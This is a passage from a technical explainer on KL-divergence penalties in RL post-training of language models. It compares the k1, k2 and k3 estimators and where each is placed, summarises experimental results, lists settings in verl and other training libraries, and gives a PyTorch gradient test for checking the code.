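Both models assign the same probabilities to the first token, so its log-ratio is zero and the token-level gradient on the first choice is 0. But the policy can lower the total KL by choosing B less often. Raising B's logit increases its probability at a rate of ½ × ½ = 0.25, so the true gradient is 0.25 × 0.193 = 0.048. The difference matters most when the reward keeps the models' distributions different after B. The intended objective then discourages choosing B because of the divergence that follows, but the token-level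 loss never does.

Tang and Munos give three estimators of the full gradient. Write k1ₜ for the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) at token t and sₜ for the score function of that token's choice. The full-sequence estimator treats the response as a single choice:

(Σₜ k1ₜ)(Σₜ sₜ)

In the example, its component for B's first-token logit is 0.235 when the more likely second token follows B, −0.458 when the less likely one does, and 0 when the first token is A. The average is the correct 0.048, but the standard deviation is 0.20, about four times the average.

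The leave-one-out estimator reduces this noise by subtracting a baseline from each response's Σₜ k1ₜ. The baseline is the average total log-ratio of the other responses in the batch. It adds no bias because those responses are independent of the one it is subtracted from.

The cumulative estimator pairs each token only with its own log-ratio and later ones:

Σₜ sₜ (k1ₜ + k1ₜ₊₁ + … + k1_T)

where T is the last token. Earlier log-ratios are already fixed when the policy chooses token t, and sₜ averages to zero given the text so far, so their products with sₜ are pure noise. Dropping them removes almost half of the terms. What is left splits into two parts: the products sₜ·k1ₜ, which a correct token-level loss already supplies, and the products with later log-ratios, which it omits.

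k3 in a token-level loss doesn't supply even the first part. It gives forward-KL gradients for each next token, in contexts written by the policy. The forward KL of whole responses would need contexts written by the reference model, so Tang and Munos conclude that the sum isn't even a partial gradient of either sequence-level KL.

They tested the estimators by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one on 7,500 mathematics prompts, minimising the KL of whole responses. Putting k3 in the loss reduced the KL only a little. The correct token-level gradient lowered it, the full-sequence estimator lowered it faster, and the leave-one-out and cumulative estimators were faster still. Two models of such different sizes start with very different output distributions, which is when the choice of gradient should matter most.

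Yao and colleagues use the cumulative estimator in GRPO. Their method, FRPO, computes the group-normalised advantage from the reward alone and then subtracts β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end. Including the KL in the reward before normalisation would rescale the KL too, and their runs that did this collapsed. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with FRPO solved 45% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, against 22% when trained using GRPO with the KL in the loss. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 42% with FRPO and 51% with GRPO.

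### Why "unbiased" stops at the token

Yao and colleagues stress that importance weighting doesn't add the missing future terms, and that including those terms doesn't correct for old samples. Correcting exactly for both problems requires weighting each old response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, which is the product of ρ over all its tokens. Li and Liu call this the theoretically "purest" estimator in their analysis of training on old samples.

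The product is extremely noisy for long responses. Suppose ρ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.05 at every token, whatever the preceding text. The average squared weight is then 1.0025 to the power of the response's length in tokens, which is about 12 for 1,000 tokens and 22,000 for 4,000. The usual estimate of effective sample size divides the number of samples by this figure, so 22,000 responses of 4,000 tokens would be equivalent to about one fresh response. *A Comedy of Estimators* describes this variance as the obstacle to unbiased sequence-level gradients on old samples.

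DeepSeek's correction avoids the problem by using one ρ per token. Its gradient is unbiased for the KL between the two models' next-token distributions in a given context. It doesn't correct for how often each context occurs, which still depends on the old policy. If the old policy chose B 60% of the time in the two-token example, the penalty on the second token after B would be 20% too strong. The gradient on the first choice would still be 0 instead of 0.048. GRPO also averages the penalty over each response's tokens, whereas the KL of the response is a sum, so a token in a long response counts for less than one in a short response.

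Tang and Munos point out that old responses can be used without weights if the penalty is the squared log-ratio of the whole response, which is the sequence version of k2. At the optimum of the reverse-KL objective, R(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is the same for every response. An update that multiplies each response's score function by this quantity minus its average is therefore zero at the optimum, whichever policy generated the responses. Away from the optimum, however, the update follows the gradient of the KL-penalised objective only if the responses come from the current policy.

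## Choosing a penalty, setting it up and checking it

Experiments on language models mostly agree with the derivations, and the settings with useless or harmful gradients fail in training. It is less clear how much better a correct reverse-KL penalty is than k3 in the loss, partly because some experiments compare the two at the same β and others at the same KL.

### Training experiments

*A Comedy of Estimators* reports the broadest comparison. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, using fresh samples and values of β from 0.05 to 1.

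With k1 in the loss, Qwen trained normally at β = 0.05, much as it did without a penalty, but became unstable at β = 1. The paper's text and figure caption give conflicting results for β = 0.1. Llama was unstable at every value except 0.1. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and in both cases a smaller β gave better scores.

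At β = 0.05, Qwen did better with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. Its average relative gain was 6.21% on two mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.94%) than in the sciences (3.65%), so the large out-of-domain gain may be particular to Qwen.

Another run used k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores its full gradient. At β = 0.1, this run did better than k3 in the loss alone, and on the science questions it also did better than k1 in the reward. Both k3 runs used the same estimator, so the difference between them must come from the gradient.

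The researchers also tested training on old samples by letting generation lag behind training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle, with β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty. k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilized it, but the other two settings did not. Qwen2.5-7B behaved the same way on MATH, and k1 in the reward again gave the better final scores. But when the Qwen3 model was trained on fresh samples to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, it did best with no penalty.

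Tang and Munos found much less difference between the two stable penalties. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH and plotted its reward against its KL from the reference. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves, which they attribute to the two directions of KL being nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference. k1 in the loss needed the most KL to reach the same reward. The choice between k3 and the correct gradient made a large difference only in their imitation experiment, where the policy started far from the reference.

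Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with β = 0.5 and fresh samples. With k1 in the loss, training was almost indistinguishable from training without a penalty. With k2 in the loss, the policy stayed closer to the reference than with k3, rewards were steadier, and entropy was slightly higher, meaning token choices were more varied. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports lower entropy with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. These entropy results seem to conflict, because k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same gradient for a single token. However, the experiments differed in their models, values of β and treatment of later tokens, so the effect on entropy remains unsettled.

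k3 in the loss can also fail outright when the code applies it to whole responses. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, trained a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens in any order, to solve Sudoku puzzles. Such a model has no convenient next-token probabilities, so they approximated the log-probability of the whole response and put each estimator in the loss:

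- With k1, the KL estimate fell far below zero, the gradient kept growing and the reward collapsed.
- With k3, the gradient had occasional extreme spikes and the reward stayed low.
- With k2, training was stable and reached the highest reward.

The spikes come from the r in k3, which is about 22,000 if the log-ratios of a response's tokens add up to 10. GRPO avoids this sum because it computes k3 separately for each token, so the Sudoku result is evidence of a problem with whole-response ratios, not with ordinary GRPO.

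### Equal β does not mean equal KL

*A Comedy of Estimators* compares its settings at equal β, so part of the measured gap may come from differences in penalty strength. Only k1 in the reward penalises a token for later divergence, and the two multipliers differ when r is not 1. Because both models scored better with a smaller β, a setting with a stronger penalty would have been at a disadvantage.

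The paper measured the forward KL for Qwen, which stayed lower with k3 in the loss. A forward-KL penalty should have this effect, but the result doesn't show which policy had moved further in reverse KL. Tang and Munos's plots avoid this problem by comparing rewards at the same KL, though only for a policy close to its reference.

A fair comparison tunes β separately for each setting until the runs reach the same KL. A controller can do this automatically. According to the RLHF Book, the first work to apply RLHF to language models used

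e = clip[(KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2]

new β = β(1 + 0.1e)

When the KL is too high, the controller raises β by at most 2% per update, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. The controller works only if the penalty pulls the policy back. With k3 in the reward, a higher β can increase the KL, which makes the controller raise β again.

### Making the choice

A penalty uses memory, because the reference model has to score every response, and can slow learning. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the penalty. The documentation for TRL, a widely used training library, also sets β to zero in its *Paper Index* recipe for GSPO, another variant. ProRL, a method for long training runs, keeps k2 in the loss and periodically resets the reference model. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that a penalty helps prevent overfitting and keep long runs stable.

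Leaving out the penalty is easiest to justify when a program can check the answers, the samples are fresh and the run is short. There is good reason to keep it if the policy could exploit a learned reward model or if the samples are very old. In either case, comparing against a run with β = 0 shows whether the penalty has any effect.

With fresh samples, k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are both sound choices. k1 in the reward suits PPO and can discourage tokens that lead to later divergence. GRPO's normalisation would rescale a penalty in the reward, so it is simpler to use k2 in the loss or to subtract k1 from the advantage after normalising. When large updates are the main worry, Liu and colleagues suggest a penalty like the one in MiniMax-01, whose multiplier stays between −1 and 1.

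When samples come from an older policy, the penalty needs the importance weight ρ. A k1 penalty in the reward is weighted by ρ automatically. A penalty in the loss can be either ρ·k3, with the gradient flowing through ρ, or ρ·k2, with ρ held constant.

k3 is still useful for logging the KL per token, as long as the ratios are moderate. It helps to log k1 alongside it. On any batch, the average of k3 minus the average of k1 equals the average of r − 1, which should be close to zero. A persistent gap suggests that the samples didn't come from the policy whose probabilities the code is using, or that the batches are missing rare tokens with very large ratios.

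### Library settings

The training library verl turns off the KL penalties in both the reward and the loss by default, according to its *Config Explanation* (October 2026). The page recommends turning on the loss penalty for GRPO, which then uses k3 with a coefficient of 0.001. The reward penalty uses k1 by default. Its coefficient is 0.005 in the sample configuration, but the text gives the default as 0.001, so it is safer to set the value explicitly.

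The same estimator name has a different effect in each placement:

| verl option | Effect in the loss (`kl_loss_type`) | Effect in the reward (`kl_penalty`) |
|---|---|---|
| `kl` (k1) | Noise with no pull | Reverse-KL gradient; default |
| `mse` (k2) | Reverse-KL gradient | Wrong gradient |
| `low_var_kl` (k3) | Forward-KL gradient, subject to a cap; default | Wrong gradient; collapsed in experiments |
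| `k1+`, `k3+` | Logs k1 or k3, uses k2's gradient | Same as without the plus |
| `abs` | Gradient of the total absolute difference in probabilities | Wrong gradient |
| `full` | Error: not implemented | Error: not implemented |

verl caps k3 at 10 per token, a limit that isn't in the formula, and a capped value has no gradient. The cap applies when r exceeds about 13.6, so k3 in the loss stops correcting tokens that the policy has made much less likely than the reference does. Suppose the policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.995 and 0.005, and the reference gives each 0.5. The average gradient for the first logit is 0.495 without the cap and 0.0025 with it. The cap prevents very large updates, but in this example it also removes almost all of the penalty's gradient. `k3+` avoids this problem because the cap affects only its logged value. `k3+` raised an error in an earlier version,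 and verl has since added tests of its value and gradient.

verl doesn't offer a weighted k3. Its KL function receives only the current and reference log-probabilities, and ρ also requires those of the old policy. A separate feature, rollout correction, can weight the reward term for old samples, but these weights don't reach a KL term in the loss. Old samples are also common in verl: the sample configuration splits a batch of 1,024 prompts into mini-batches of 256, so three of every four updates use samples from an older policy. For these, k1 in the reward is the better option.

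The equivalent settings in other libraries are:

| Library | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty=kl` | k1 in the reward |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator` set to `k1`, `use_kl_loss` left unset | k1 in the reward |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` | k1 in the reward |
| TRL | `beta` in `GRPOConfig` | Strength of the KL penalty; 0 turns it off |

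The OpenRLHF and SkyRL settings come from *A Comedy of Estimators*, and option names can change between versions. In June 2025, Tang and Munos named TRL among the projects that put token-level KL estimates in the loss. One way to check whether a library supports a weighted KL loss is to see whether its KL function takes the old policy's log-probabilities. Trinity's does, according to AgentScope's *trinity.algorithm.kl_fn.kl_fn module*, but that alone doesn't show that the code uses them as a weight.

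### Signs of a wrong setting

**If results are no different from those with β = 0**, the most likely causes are k1 in the loss and a β that is too small. Raising β tenfold will lower the KL if β was too small, but will only add noise if k1 is in the loss. If the KL rises with β, the code may have k3 in the reward or a sign error.

**Negative KL estimates.** The average of k1 over a single batch can be negative, especially when the policy is close to the reference. If it stays negative over many batches, the samples or the probabilities are wrong. k2 and k3 can't reveal this problem because they are never negative.

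**Gradient spikes** point to k3 with very large ratios r. The largest r in each batch is worth logging, along with whether the code computes r per token or per response.

Using k3 in the reward or k1 in the loss has caused training to collapse. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes another collapse that occurs when every response in a group gets the same reward. All advantages are then zero, only the KL term has a gradient, and the model ends up repeating garbage. A correct penalty acting alone should bring the policy back to the reference, so if this happens, the penalty is worth inspecting as well as the reward. Verma advises stopping a run or returning to an earlier checkpoint if the KL jumps while scores on held-out problems fall.

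The logged KL can be misleading too. verl's `ppo_kl` compares the policy with the old policy, not with the reference, so it can stay near zero while the model drifts far from the reference. Verma also reports a verl bug that counted padding as part of unfinished responses, which distorted the KL. A quick check is whether k1, k2 and k3 are zero on every token before the first update, as they should be, apart from rounding, if training starts from the reference model.

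### Testing the code with two responses

The two-response example, with a policy of (0.8, 0.2) and a reference of (0.5, 0.5), can test a KL penalty in a few seconds. A batch with eight copies of the first response and two of the second matches the policy's probabilities exactly, so the batch average equals the true average and there is no sampling noise. In PyTorch:

```python
import torch

logits = torch.tensor([4.0, 1.0]).log().requires_grad_()
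y = torch.tensor([0] * 8 + [1] * 2)
logp = logits.log_softmax(0)[y]
logp_ref = torch.full((10,), 0.5).log()

loss = kl_loss(logp, logp_ref).mean()   # the function to test
loss.backward()
print(logits.grad[0])                   # should be 0.222
```

You can test a penalty in the reward by replacing the loss with `(k.detach() * logp).mean()`, where `k` is the estimate for each response. This is the policy-gradient loss when the task reward is zero and β is 1.

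For old samples, use seven copies of the first response and three of the second, and set the old policy's probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer is still 0.222. Other results identify common mistakes:

| Batch | Gradient | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | k1 in the loss |
| Fresh | 0.300 | k3 in the loss |
| Fresh | −0.078 | k3 in the reward |
| Old | −0.100 | k1 in the loss without ρ |
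| Old | 0.413 | k3 in the loss without ρ |
| Old | 0.286 | k2 or k3+ in the loss without ρ |
| Old | 0.300 | k3 in the loss with ρ held constant |
| Old | 0.136 | k1 in the reward, computed with the old policy's probabilities |

It also helps to run the test through the full advantage calculation. With k1 in the reward and fresh samples, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the result from 0.222 to 0.400, or to 0.379 if the code divides by n − 1 when computing the variance. Changing β doesn't affect the result, because the division cancels β when the task rewards are equal. A leave-one-out baseline gives 0.246 on this batch, which is 10/9 of the correct value. The factor of 10/9 comes from the batch's fixed proportions, not from an error in the code, and it disappears on average when the responses are sampled independently.
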